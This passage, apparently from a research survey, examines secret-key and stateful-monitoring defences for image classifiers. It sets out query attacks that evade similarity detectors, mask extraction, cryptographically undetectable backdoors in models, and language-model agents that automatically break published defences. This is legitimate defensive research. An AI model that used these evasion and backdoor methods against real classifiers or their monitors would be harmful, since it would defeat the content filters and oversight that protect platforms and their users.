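| QEBA | 98 | 1,294 | 50 | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81 | 145 | 93 | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | 98 | 3,302 | 38 | 4,262 |

On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended model, so Blacklight less than doubled the number of queries needed. The perturbation bound of 0.05 is looser than the usual 8/255, and a tighter one would presumably make all these attacks harder.

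Making Blacklight stricter did not help much. When Feng and colleagues raised its threshold to catch less similar queries as well, it rejected 0.9% of ordinary images instead of 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also considered a system that returns random labels instead of rejecting queries, so that attackers can't tell when they have been detected. But someone who submitted the same photograph twice might then get a wrong label, so an attacker could cause an error without altering the image.

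Every detector of this kind must trade missed attacks against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of methods.

### Judging the whole sequence of queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues reply that the adapted attacks keep the similarity between each pair of queries below the threshold but still leave a recognisable pattern across queries. Their system, Query Provenance Analysis, links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are barely similar. The linked queries form clusters, and the system adds up the similarities within each cluster.

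Suppose an attacker sends 100 queries, each sharing 10% of its hashes with its nearest neighbour. Blacklight would accept them all, because its threshold is 50%. But linking the queries forms a cluster with 99 links, whose similarities add up to 9.9. Two nearly identical holiday photographs that share 90% of their hashes form a cluster with a total of only 0.9. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then checks whether their shape resembles that of an attack.

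Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded against this system 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar detector. The highest success rate against this system was 20%, for the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where some images needed fewer than ten queries. The system can't detect attacks that short because it examines only clusters of more than 15 queries.

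It also caused far fewer false alarms than Blacklight when ordinary queries resembled each other. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, it wrongly rejected 0.23%, while Blacklight wrongly rejected 31.68%, which would make Blacklight impractical for a service that receives video.

Li, Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on their own system, using an attack built to stay below a threshold for pairs of images. They let the attack adapt to the system's rejections, but did not test one designed to break up the clusters, for example by working on many unrelated pictures and making a little progress on each. Blacklight also looked nearly perfect until someone designed an attack for it.

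Their estimate of how long an attack would take if the attacker waits for the system to erase its records is also optimistic. They divide an average of 6,721 queries per attack by about 20 queries before detection and get 333 days. But attacks that need many queries raise that average considerably. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and the system took about 45 to detect it, so an attacker who sent just under 45 queries a day would need about four days.

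### The price of a flagged query

Many services already punish one kind of query without comparing images at all. A social network that recognises a banned picture may block it and eventually suspend the account, while an ordinary picture costs the uploader nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker's main expense is "flagged" queries, meaning those that the classifier recognises as bad. They write the total cost as

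Q · c + F · p,

where Q is the number of queries, F the number of flagged ones, c the small cost of any query and p the penalty for a flagged one. From the rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that p is 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as c.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure because the system flags at least half of their queries. RayS, for example, had 244 of its 328 queries flagged. Many of these flagged queries come from searching for the decision boundary by halving. Suppose the boundary lies among 1,000 steps between a harmless image and a banned one. Halving takes ten queries, and the system flags about five. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one step at a time may need 1,000 queries, but the system flags only the last. A compromise is to move in steps of 32 until the system flags an image, then return to the last unflagged image and move one step at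 a time from there. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

With changes like these, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by factors of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for OPT, an old and inefficient attack, and even the improved version made only 1.4 times fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump. The attacks that minimise ℓ2 distance also needed hundreds of times more queries overall. In practice, the changes helped RayS most. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, it reached a median change of 32/255 with 79 flagged queries instead of 172, while total queries rose only from 225 to 311. A change that large is noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta did, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25.

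Moving in small steps produces long series of almost identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against a similarity detector, and Feng and colleagues' attackers did not try to avoid flagged content. A service that penalises both near-identical queries and queries with flagged content would be harder to attack than either set of results suggests.

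### Extracting a shared secret once

An attacker who uses queries to search for adversarial examples has to start again with every picture, which gives the defender another chance to notice. If all users share the same secret transformation, an attacker has to extract it only once. Suppose 1,000 people each want to get one picture past AI-Guardian. If they all use HopSkipJump, at roughly 1,000 queries each, the defender has about a million queries in which to detect the attacks. If one person instead extracts the trigger with 785 queries and publishes it, anyone with a copy of the network f can run PGD offline and submit only the finished image.

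The defender may not know about the leak. Giving each customer a separate key to prevent sharing would require training a separate model for each customer. The same problem arises when attackers copy a whole classifier. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, point out that someone who has reverse-engineered a paid service no longer needs to subscribe to it.

But Miller and colleagues also think the copying itself should be easy to notice. The method they were criticising queries a classifier with randomly generated inputs, which look nothing like genuine examples of any class, so each one is suspicious by itself. They argue that spreading the queries over many automated accounts would not help the attacker, even if each account made only ten.

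They did not test this, but it is a good objection to the extraction attacks as originally run. A legitimate user would have no reason to send a handwriting recogniser 784 black images with one white dot each. These images are also nearly identical, so Blacklight should reject most of them. The mosaic of grey squares that reveals a block-wise shuffle would look just as odd.

However, the attacker may be able to use ordinary pictures. In the four-pixel example, each score gives one linear equation for the unknown weights, so almost any five unrelated images would do. The black image and the single white pixels only made the arithmetic easy. For AI-Guardian, an attacker with f could submit about 157 genuine handwritten digits and try to fit the mask and pattern at the same time, if gradient descent can solve that problem. Neither an unusual-image detector nor a similarity detector would be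 likely to flag these queries. Miller and colleagues note that attackers may not have genuine examples in specialised fields, but photographs and handwritten digits are easy to get.

Hiding the scores helps most when the service also monitors queries. An ordinary digit usually lies far from any decision boundary, so its label would be the same under many secrets and reveals little about which one the defender is using. To learn more from labels, the attacker has to work close to a boundary, and the known ways of doing so require either near-duplicates or strange mixtures of two images. Combining hidden scores with monitoring may therefore protect the secret quite well, although these papers do not test the combination against an extraction attack.

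### Does the protection come from the key or the monitoring?

Against attackers who search by queries, monitoring provides the protection, and a shuffling key would add nothing, because HopSkipJump and SPSA need the same number of queries with or without it. AprilPyone and Kiya's block-shuffled model, which had a key but no monitoring, resisted query attacks no better than an undefended one. Li, Shan and colleagues used Blacklight to monitor ordinary classifiers with no secret transformation, and the standard attacks failed completely. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used ordinary classifiers when they reduced the adapted attacks to 4.08%.

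The key could still help against transfer attacks, which monitoring can't stop. The attacker prepares an image on a substitute model and submits it once, so there is no earlier query for it to resemble. Feng and colleagues leave these attacks aside as a separate problem, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their detector must be combined with a defence against them. The evidence that a secret transformation can provide that defence is mixed. Examples made on unkeyed substitutes failed in MaungMaung and colleagues' tests but nearly always succeeded in some of Tanaka and colleagues' tests.

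## Can any secret be proved to withstand queries?

Particular attacks defeated the secrets described so far, so a better secret might survive. To prove that it would, a defender could argue either that the model's answers contain too little information to reveal the secret, or that they contain enough but nobody could compute the secret from them. Ciphers rely on the second argument. A few messages and their encrypted versions usually determine a 128-bit key, but nobody knows how to find it in a realistic time.

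### How much can one answer reveal?

Suppose the defended model returns one of ten labels. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most 10^q possible sequences of answers, and can name one key for each sequence. Pixel shuffling in 4 by 4 blocks has 48! keys, so an attacker who must always find the right one needs

10^q ≥ 48! ≈ 1.24 × 10⁶¹, which gives q ≥ 62.

Each label carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, and the key has about 203. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't reduce the minimum number of queries needed, because the number of possible label sequences stays the same. After 30 queries, the attacker's chance of guessing a randomly drawn key is below one in 10³¹.

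The number of queries actually needed can be close to such a lower bound or far above it. The sensitivity attack on watermarks almost reaches its bound, while the mosaic attack on block shuffling would take just under 300 label queries, nearly five times the minimum. If the model returns scores, the bound almost disappears. Ten scores with six decimal places have at most about 10⁶⁰ combinations, so counting alone rules out only an attack that uses a single query.

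The floor also applies only to attackers who want the key. If a defender shuffles all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, there are about 10⁹³⁸¹ possible orders, so finding the right one takes at least 9,382 label queries. But HopSkipJump, which a shuffle doesn't slow down, usually finds an adversarial example within 8/255 of the original image after about 1,000 queries. A thousand labels carry at most 11% of the information in the key, so the attacker can fool the model while most of the key is provably still secret.

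### Secret linear sketches

A proof shows that queries defeat every possible design of one kind of secret transformation, the linear sketch. A linear sketch is a short summary of a long list of numbers. For example, a shop might keep r weighted totals of its sales instead of separate figures for all n products. If A is the matrix of weights, with r rows and n columns, the summary of a list x is Ax. A program that answers questions from this summary computes f(Ax), which has the same form as a defended model f(t(x)).

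Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, consider a program that has to tell vectors with a small ℓ2 norm from vectors with a large one. It must answer 0 if the norm is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B, and it may give either answer in between. The attacker can submit any vector x but sees only the answer and doesn't know A.

The program's weakness is that r is smaller than n, so some changes to x have no effect on Ax. Take n = 2 and a single row, A = (0.6, 0.8). The lists (0, 0) and (80, −60) both give Ax = 0, although their lengths are 0 and 100. The program must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. An attacker who knows A can find such a pair immediately. The attack finds out enough about A from the answers:

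1. Submit many random lists drawn from a bell curve, and keep those that the program calls long.
2. Find the direction in which the kept lists vary most. The program can judge length only from the part of a list that affects Ax, so the lists it calls long lean slightly towards the directions that A measures. One list reveals very little, but a large collection reveals one of these directions almost exactly.
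3. Draw new lists at right angles to every direction found so far, with a little extra noise to hide small errors in the estimates, and repeat.

After at most r rounds, the attacker has found nearly all the directions that A measures. The remaining lists hardly affect the summary, so the program can no longer estimate their length.

Hardt and Woodruff prove that the attack succeeds with high probability against any sketch unless r is almost as large as n, using a number of queries at most polynomial in r and B. Their proof allows f to be any function, even one that takes unlimited time to compute, while the attack runs in polynomial time. A designer therefore can't make the sketch secure by putting cryptography inside f. The result also covers programs that add fresh randomness to their answers.

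The polynomial is enormous, though. Each round uses batches of queries whose size grows as B¹³n¹¹, apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 100, n¹¹ alone is 10²². The proof shows that no sketch is safe in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical attack. Attacks on particular sketches can need far fewer queries. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that breaks the standard version of a popular sketch with about as many queries as the sketch has entries. It also describes a modified sketch that tolerates a number of queries proportional to the square of its size.

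A defender could divide the rows of A into blocks and answer each round from a new block, so that what the attacker learned in one round would be useless in the next. Hardt and Woodruff point out that this would stop an attacker who used far fewer than r rounds. This is a form of key replacement, but the defender eventually runs out of new keys.

The theorem does not cover a pixel shuffle, which discards nothing and so has r = n. It is more relevant to a secret linear transformation that shrinks the image. Even then, the attacker's final input may look nothing like a photograph, whereas an adversarial example must stay close to one. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents the theorem as a basic limit on linear sketches, but the theorem is not a general proof that image classifiers with secret transformations must fail.

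### Classifiers that need many queries

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove results in the opposite direction. They ask how many queries an attacker needs in order to do at least half as well as a white-box attacker, who can find every adversarial example that exists. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the distribution of the data and the correct labels. The only secrets are the training examples and any random choices made during training, which together serve as a key.

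The proof counts attack plans instead of keys. A plan is a rule that assigns a small change to every possible input. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can end up with at most 2^q different plans. Let P be the largest share of possible classifiers against which any single plan works. All the plans together then cover at most a share 2^q · P. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, this share must be at least 1 − κ, so

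q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P).

For example, if no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

This is a better measure of protection than the number of keys, because a large key space is useless if one plan works for most keys. Tanaka and colleagues' examples nearly always fooled a network with a secret 4 by 4 shuffle. If those examples worked equally well under most other keys, P would be close to 1 and the guaranteed number of queries would be zero.

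Głuch and Urbanke prove a strong bound for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their artificial task has two parallel lines of length m, one for each class, with 2m training points placed on them at random. Where one line has a long gap, an input's closest training point may be on the other line, which makes the classifier mislabel it. Finding gaps in one place doesn't help an attacker find distant ones, so an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m to achieve a fixed share of the white-box attacker's success.

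A straight-line classifier for the same task has no such protection. An attacker can find two points on the boundary with two binary searches, and those points determine the whole line, no matter how large the training set was.

The nearest-neighbour bound applies to an attacker who wants to cause errors all along the two lines. An attacker who wants the classifier to mislabel one particular input needs to explore only the area around it. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the number of queries needed to attack a given point is a separate question. That question is often the more important one for a secret-transformation defence, since an attacker may only want to get one banned picture past a filter.

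Their other example is a simple neural network that squares its internal values. It has to separate points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in d dimensions. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect roughly d² queries to be enough for an attack. They conjecture that an attack needs at least about d queries, but prove this only for a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere.

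A more general theorem links the number of queries to accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the share of inputs that have an adversarial example. Suppose also that, over all the training sets the defender might have drawn, the chance of an error at any point near the data is at most Cδ. Then

q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ)).

Even in the most favourable case, C = 1, the guarantee is small for a realistic classifier. If 1% of clean images are misclassified and every image has an adversarial example, the formula guarantees only six queries. In an earlier experiment on the two spheres, with d = 500, the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet about half the points had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.18. Even that error rate would guarantee only 64 queries. For real photographs, C would probably be much larger than 1 because some pictures are far harder than others,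 which would lower the guarantee further.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that works with any accurate classifier. It adds random choices that the attacker doesn't know, so it resembles a keyed defence with a proof. It at most doubles the error rate, and the guaranteed number of queries is proportional to

ε / (√d · ε′),

where ε is the distance between the classes and ε′ is the size of the attacker's change. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Ignoring the unknown constant, a guarantee of 1,000 queries would therefore hold only for changes about 55,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes. They write that a similar defence requiring a number of queries exponential in d would arguably solve the whole problem, but nobody has such a defence.

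### A trigger that queries cannot reproduce

Computational hardness can protect a secret much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how to build a trigger that nobody without the key can copy. They study such triggers as a threat. For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a loan-approval model, and the company might secretly train it so that a few small changes to any application get it approved.

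Their trigger is a digital signature. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Only the signer can produce a signature for a new message, even if others have seen signatures on many earlier messages.

To plant the trigger in a classifier h, the company divides each input into three parts: the main content w, a requested answer y and a space s for a signature. The altered model is

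h̃(w, y, s) = y if s is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, s) otherwise.

To activate the trigger, the company fills in the answer it wants, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into s. In a two-class image classifier, it could store the answer and signature in the least significant bits of some pixel values. A 512-bit signature and a one-bit answer would change at most 513 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each by 1/255.

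Someone without the signing key can't find any input on which h and h̃ give different answers, because such an input would have to contain a forged signature. This holds even if they have all of h̃, which contains the verification key but not the signing key. Seeing inputs that the company has already signed doesn't help either, since each signature is valid for only one combination of w and y. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that secure digital signatures exist.

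AI-Guardian's trigger is different, because the server adds the same pattern to every image. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that anyone who sees a fixed activation value once can reuse it, so its backdoor also requires a signature specific to each input. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows that hiding a trigger well is not enough. They prove that no efficient method can detect the trigger in the network's weights, but the owner activates it by adding the same vector to every input. Anyone who has one input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

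The signature trigger satisfies both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret. Queries reveal nothing useful about the signing key, and the owner can generate a new pair of keys without retraining h. But the classifier is no more robust than before. Suppose PGD on h turns a picture of a cat into one labelled "dog". Unless the altered picture happens to contain a valid signature, which is extremely unlikely, h̃ processes it in exactly the same way as h:

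h̃(x′) = h(x′) ≠ correct label.

Every such adversarial example for h therefore also works on h̃, with the same small change, and an attacker with queries can find it by the usual methods. The signing key remains safe, and its owner can even create additional adversarial examples that nobody else could find. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that seeing triggered inputs does not make new adversarial examples easier to find. Such examples may already be easy to find without triggered inputs.

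If h had no adversarial examples of its own, almost every input to h̃ would still have one, but nobody without the signing key could find any in a realistic time. Tests could not distinguish h̃ from a truly robust classifier.

### Robustness from computational hardness

A defender could use the same idea to make adversarial examples hard to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, prove that this is possible for specially constructed tasks. They start with an ordinary task and a classifier h that has adversarial examples, and then change the task so that every input arrives in the form

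(x, s, [v]).

The first part, x, is the original input. The second is a short signature of x, and the third is the verification key v, written in an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition to recover a message after some of it has changed. The new classifier recovers v and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns h(x); otherwise, it reports tampering and returns no label.

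An attacker who wants a wrong label has two options:

- Change x and forge a signature for the new version. This is computationally infeasible.
- Change x, sign it with a different key, and replace v with the matching verification key. The signature would then be valid, but the attacker would have to change a large part of [v] before the classifier recovered a different key. That would exceed the permitted number of changes.

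A new signature for the original x does not help the attacker, because the label would stay the same. Garg and colleagues prove that an attacker with realistic computing power can raise the error rate only negligibly above h's ordinary error rate within the permitted number of changes. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could produce one by finding an adversarial example for h and trying every possible signature until one worked.

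The classifier in this construction has no secret. It reads the verification key from the input, and the process that creates each input generates a new pair of keys. Access to the whole classifier and unlimited queries does not give attackers the signing key they need, because the classifier never contains it.

The method works because honest inputs already carry a signature before the attacker receives them. Natural images carry nothing that certifies their pixel values, so the classifier would reject every ordinary picture as tampered with. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can give similar protection for natural tasks such as image classification.

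If cameras signed their photographs, the classifier could detect later alterations, but it would also reject pictures that someone had cropped or compressed for harmless reasons. It could not detect an attack in which someone put a misleading sticker on a road sign and then photographed the sign, because the camera would sign that picture too.

Another difficulty is that Garg and colleagues limit how many bits the attacker can change, whereas the usual bound for images, an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, allows a small change to every pixel value. If the signature and the encoded key were in the three least significant bits of each value, an attacker could replace all those bits without changing any value by more than 7/255, and the error-correcting code would give no protection. The classifier would have to accept only keys from an approved list, and someone would have to run a signing system for all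 legitimate images.

Garg and colleagues also give a version that always returns a label, but it is even further from ordinary classification. An input belongs to class 1 if it contains a valid signature and to class 0 otherwise. Each input in class 1 contains too many copies of its signature for an attacker to destroy within the permitted number of changes. Moving an input from class 0 to class 1 would require forging a signature. This works only because the signature defines the classes, and ordinary classes such as cat and dog don't depend on anything so hard to forge.

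Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions, if adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers cannot find them, some computational problems must be hard to solve even in typical cases. A designer who claims that efficient attackers cannot find a model's adversarial examples should therefore be able to say which problem is hard. AprilPyone and Kiya gave only the number of keys for block-wise shuffling.

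### Randomised smoothing

Another approach is to prove that there are no adversarial examples within a certain distance, so that neither secrecy nor limits on computing power are needed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter do this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

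G(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ the probability of the second most common. The label cannot change if the attacker alters the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

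The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. Changing the image by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by r, but most of the noisy copies the system might draw before and after the change still overlap. The probability of the winning label falls fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the change, separates that label from the others. It then drops from p₁ to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ).

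Similarly, the second label's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal when r = R, so the winning label cannot change while r < R.

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. No change shorter than this alters G's label, even if the attacker knows f, σ and the whole method and makes any number of queries. The random defences discussed earlier were supposed to make the average answer hard to measure. Smoothing's guarantee holds even if the attacker measures the average exactly, because the average cannot change quickly as the input changes.

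The guarantee makes no assumptions about f, but it applies only to Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance. Each image has its own radius, which is near zero when the vote is close. The guarantee also ensures only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar averaging method as a protection against hidden triggers, and warn that someone who knows the noise level can design a trigger that uses a larger change. Their proof that the method stays accurate assumes that the correct answer varies smoothly with the input.

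In practice, the defender has to estimate p₁ from a finite number of noisy copies, which limits the radius and leaves a small chance of error. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. Because p₂ can't exceed 1 − p₁, the radius is then at least 0.62 for σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, this lower bound rises only to 0.95.

These radii are small compared with the usual bound for CIFAR-10. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 makes a total change of

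(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

Certifying a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would require a p₁ so close to 1 that the defender would need trillions of noisy copies to confirm it. With σ = 1, only 96% of the copies would need to get the same label, but the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white and would hide most of the picture. Even the much weaker noise in Zimmer and colleagues' tests lowered clean accuracy considerably. A defender can recover some of this loss by training the classifier on noisy images, but cannot restore details that the noise has hidden.

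## What do these defences cost, and whom do they slow down?

A secret that attackers can defeat with queries may still be worth keeping if it burdens them more than it burdens the defender. The fullest measurements of the defender's burden come from MaungMaung and colleagues, who adapted a large ImageNet model to shuffled images. Published query counts roughly indicate the attacker's burden.

### What a key costs the defender

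A key lowers accuracy on ordinary images. MaungMaung and colleagues' unprotected model labelled 85.10% of 50,000 test images correctly. With full retraining, the keyed models scored 83.40% with 4 by 4 blocks, 82.62% with 8 by 8 and 82.02% with 16 by 16. The smallest loss, 1.7 points, means 850 more mistakes.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attackers turn up. Under attack, the unprotected model got every image wrong. The model with 4 by 4 blocks still got 78.76% right when the adversarial examples came from the public pre-trained model. If a share p of all incoming images are attacks of this kind, the key improves overall accuracy when

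78.76p > 1.70(1 − p), which gives p > 0.021.

If all mistakes are equally harmful, about one image in 47 would have to be an attack for the shuffle to make up for the 1.7 points of accuracy it loses. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, one in about 4,600 is enough. Both figures leave out attackers who query the model. A shuffle doesn't slow them down, so the defender loses the 1.7 points without getting any protection from them.

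Each new key also takes 60 processor-hours with full retraining, or 20 with LoRA. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $120 or $40 per key. Giving each of 10,000 devices its own key would cost $1.2 million or $400,000, and the manufacturer would have to pay again whenever it improved the underlying model.

The key is tiny, but every key needs its own set of weights. The full model has 86.57 million weights, which take up about 346 megabytes at four bytes each, or 3.5 terabytes for 10,000 devices. LoRA adds only 1.38 million weights per key, about 5.5 megabytes, and the devices can share the rest. Either way, the manufacturer has to send a different file to each device. But the LoRA models had lower clean accuracy (79.71% to 81.12%) than the full models, and attacks with a guessed key defeated them.

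Some designs also need more computing for every query. A vote among nine networks takes about nine times as much computing as one network, and Iijima and colleagues' random ensemble runs three or four networks per query. LINAC, which trains a small network on every picture, needs 320 training steps before it can classify a CIFAR-10 image. AI-Guardian, by contrast, adds almost no running time.

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more than the keyed defences do. The three adversarially trained ImageNet models that MaungMaung and colleagues list for comparison have clean accuracies between 77.00% and 78.92%, and accuracies between 57.70% and 59.56% under attack. The keyed models score higher on both measures, but MaungMaung and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because only their own defence relies on keeping something secret from the attacker.

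### What an attack costs

Suppose, for illustration, that an image service charges $1 per 1,000 queries. The costs below are proportional to this price.

| Attack | Queries | Cost | How often the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a common resizing setting | 49 | $0.05 | Once |
| Find AI-Guardian's mask, MNIST | 785 | $0.79 | Once |
| Find a similar mask, 224 by 224 pixels | 50,177 | $50.18 | Once |
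| Square Attack on a keyed CIFAR-10 model | up to 2,000 | up to $2 | For each image |
| HopSkipJump, typical ImageNet image | about 5,000 | about $5 | For each image |
| NATTACK on a keyed CIFAR-10 model | up to 30,000 | up to $30 | For each image |

The third row applies Carlini's formula for extracting the mask (one query per pixel, plus one more) to a larger image. The other figures come from the experiments described earlier.

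An attacker who wants to alter only a few pictures should search for each adversarial example directly. With the large mask, extraction becomes cheaper at the eleventh picture, because eleven searches at $5 each cost $55, while extraction costs about $50 plus one query per finished image. This assumes that the attacker has the network's weights and can run PGD offline.

The comparison is worse for a defender who uses block-wise shuffling. If an attacker has the weights and can see precise scores, the mosaic calculation suggests that 48 queries would reveal the key for about five cents, while replacing the key would cost the defender $120.

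Query fees are therefore a weak deterrent. A service that monitors queries can hinder attackers much more by closing their accounts. The attacker's time may also be worth more than the fees, although Carlini writes that breaking a published defence typically takes just a few hours. That estimate is for an expert, and most people who might want to fool a classifier are not experts.

### Secrecy as an added layer

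People have long disagreed about whether hiding a defence helps. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, notes that computer-security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies say loose lips sink ships. Swire, a law professor, developed a model to explain when each side is right. Secrecy can help a defender against a first attack, but the benefit fades as attackers try again and learn from the results.

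According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the model rates its factors as high or low instead of assigning numbers. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. To see why L matters, suppose a defender picks one of 100 settings, and an attack works only if the attacker guesses the right one. If the attacker can't keep track of which settings have failed, reaching a 50% chance of success takes 69 attempts. If each failure rules out one setting, it takes 50. If each answer rules out half of the remaining settings, as in a binary search, seven attempts are enough to find the right one for certain.

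In most attacks on secret transformations, the attacker can learn all or nearly all they need before submitting an adversarial example. Each query to AI-Guardian, for example, reveals whether one pixel belongs to the mask, and the attacker can make hundreds of these queries first, so they may have nothing left to learn when the real attack begins.

Schneier (2004) takes a harsher view in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, arguing that secrecy usually contributes only to a false sense of security. He was writing about a US government request to keep reports of network outages secret in case they helped terrorists. Unlike a key, an outage report can't be replaced after a leak, but his warning still applies to a defender who relies on a secret instead of other protection. A secret works as an added layer only if the system would be acceptably safe without it.

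### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A second argument for modest defences is that few attackers are as sophisticated as the ones in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, write that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had used gradients to attack a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the group for the same point about intrusion detectors, and for the view that the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor queries. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are too burdensome for what they achieve in that field.

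The lack of known cases is limited evidence, since a company that receives an adversarial image usually can't tell how someone made it. But the attacks on commercial products described earlier fit the pattern. Proofpoint's attackers looked for influential words, and Cylance's attackers added text from a video game.

But if Apruzzese and colleagues are right, their argument also weakens the case for a secret transformation. Such a defence mainly prevents attackers from computing the correct gradient, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who never intended to compute one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could use fuzzing instead, trying many random changes and keeping the best. Fuzzing works as well with a shuffle as without one. A secret transformation could still spoil some adversarial examples that an unskilled attacker has copied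 from elsewhere, but Tanaka and colleagues' tests show that it doesn't always.

### Where secrecy fits

Secrecy should help most where an attacker gets few attempts and sees little of the result. A company's internal intrusion detector can meet both conditions, because its designers do not intend outsiders to query it and an intruder may never learn whether a packet raised an alarm. The query attacks on KIDS and Anagram would then lack the answers they depend on. But if the detector visibly blocks suspicious traffic, the intruder still gets a yes-or-no answer.

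Giving every device its own key could also slow attackers down. Someone who buys a car can query its classifier as often as they like, but the next car has a different key, so they would partly have to start over. In MaungMaung and colleagues' tests, examples made with a guessed key reduced the best keyed model's accuracy only from 83.40% to 81.45%. Examples made on the public model did slightly more damage. This supports using separate keys to limit an attack's spread, provided that the manufacturer pays for full retraining.

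A public image service, a social network's upload filter and an antivirus program on a customer's computer are poor candidates for a secret transformation, because their users can test inputs repeatedly, see the results and share what they find.

### How automation lowers the skill required

Carlini supplied the ideas for his 2023 attack on AI-Guardian, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. He was sure he could have written it faster himself. GPT-4 produced each piece in under a minute and rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it made errors in the more complicated algorithms and repeated them after he corrected them. It also wrote working code for his bad ideas without warning him.

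Carlini compares working with GPT-4 to advising four undergraduates with no experience in the field on the earlier attack on the trapdoor defence and others. GPT-4 already knew the standard attacks and worked faster than the students could, but it did not learn during the project. An amateur with the same model would not have thought of lighting up one pixel at a time, and would have had trouble recognising when the code was wrong.

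Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how many defences language-model agents could break without an expert. Some were simplified versions from a self-study course, and the rest were real research code. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences but only 30% of the real ones. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%, respectively.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes a test with 24 exercises and 51 real defences. An agent receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its original level. The researchers divided the work into four steps. The table shows on how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that version, completed each step.

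| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model in a usable form | 31 |
| Make its gradients available | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it began to look for a gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the gap between exercises and real code therefore comes from untidy programming, which protects a defence only until someone cleans up the code.

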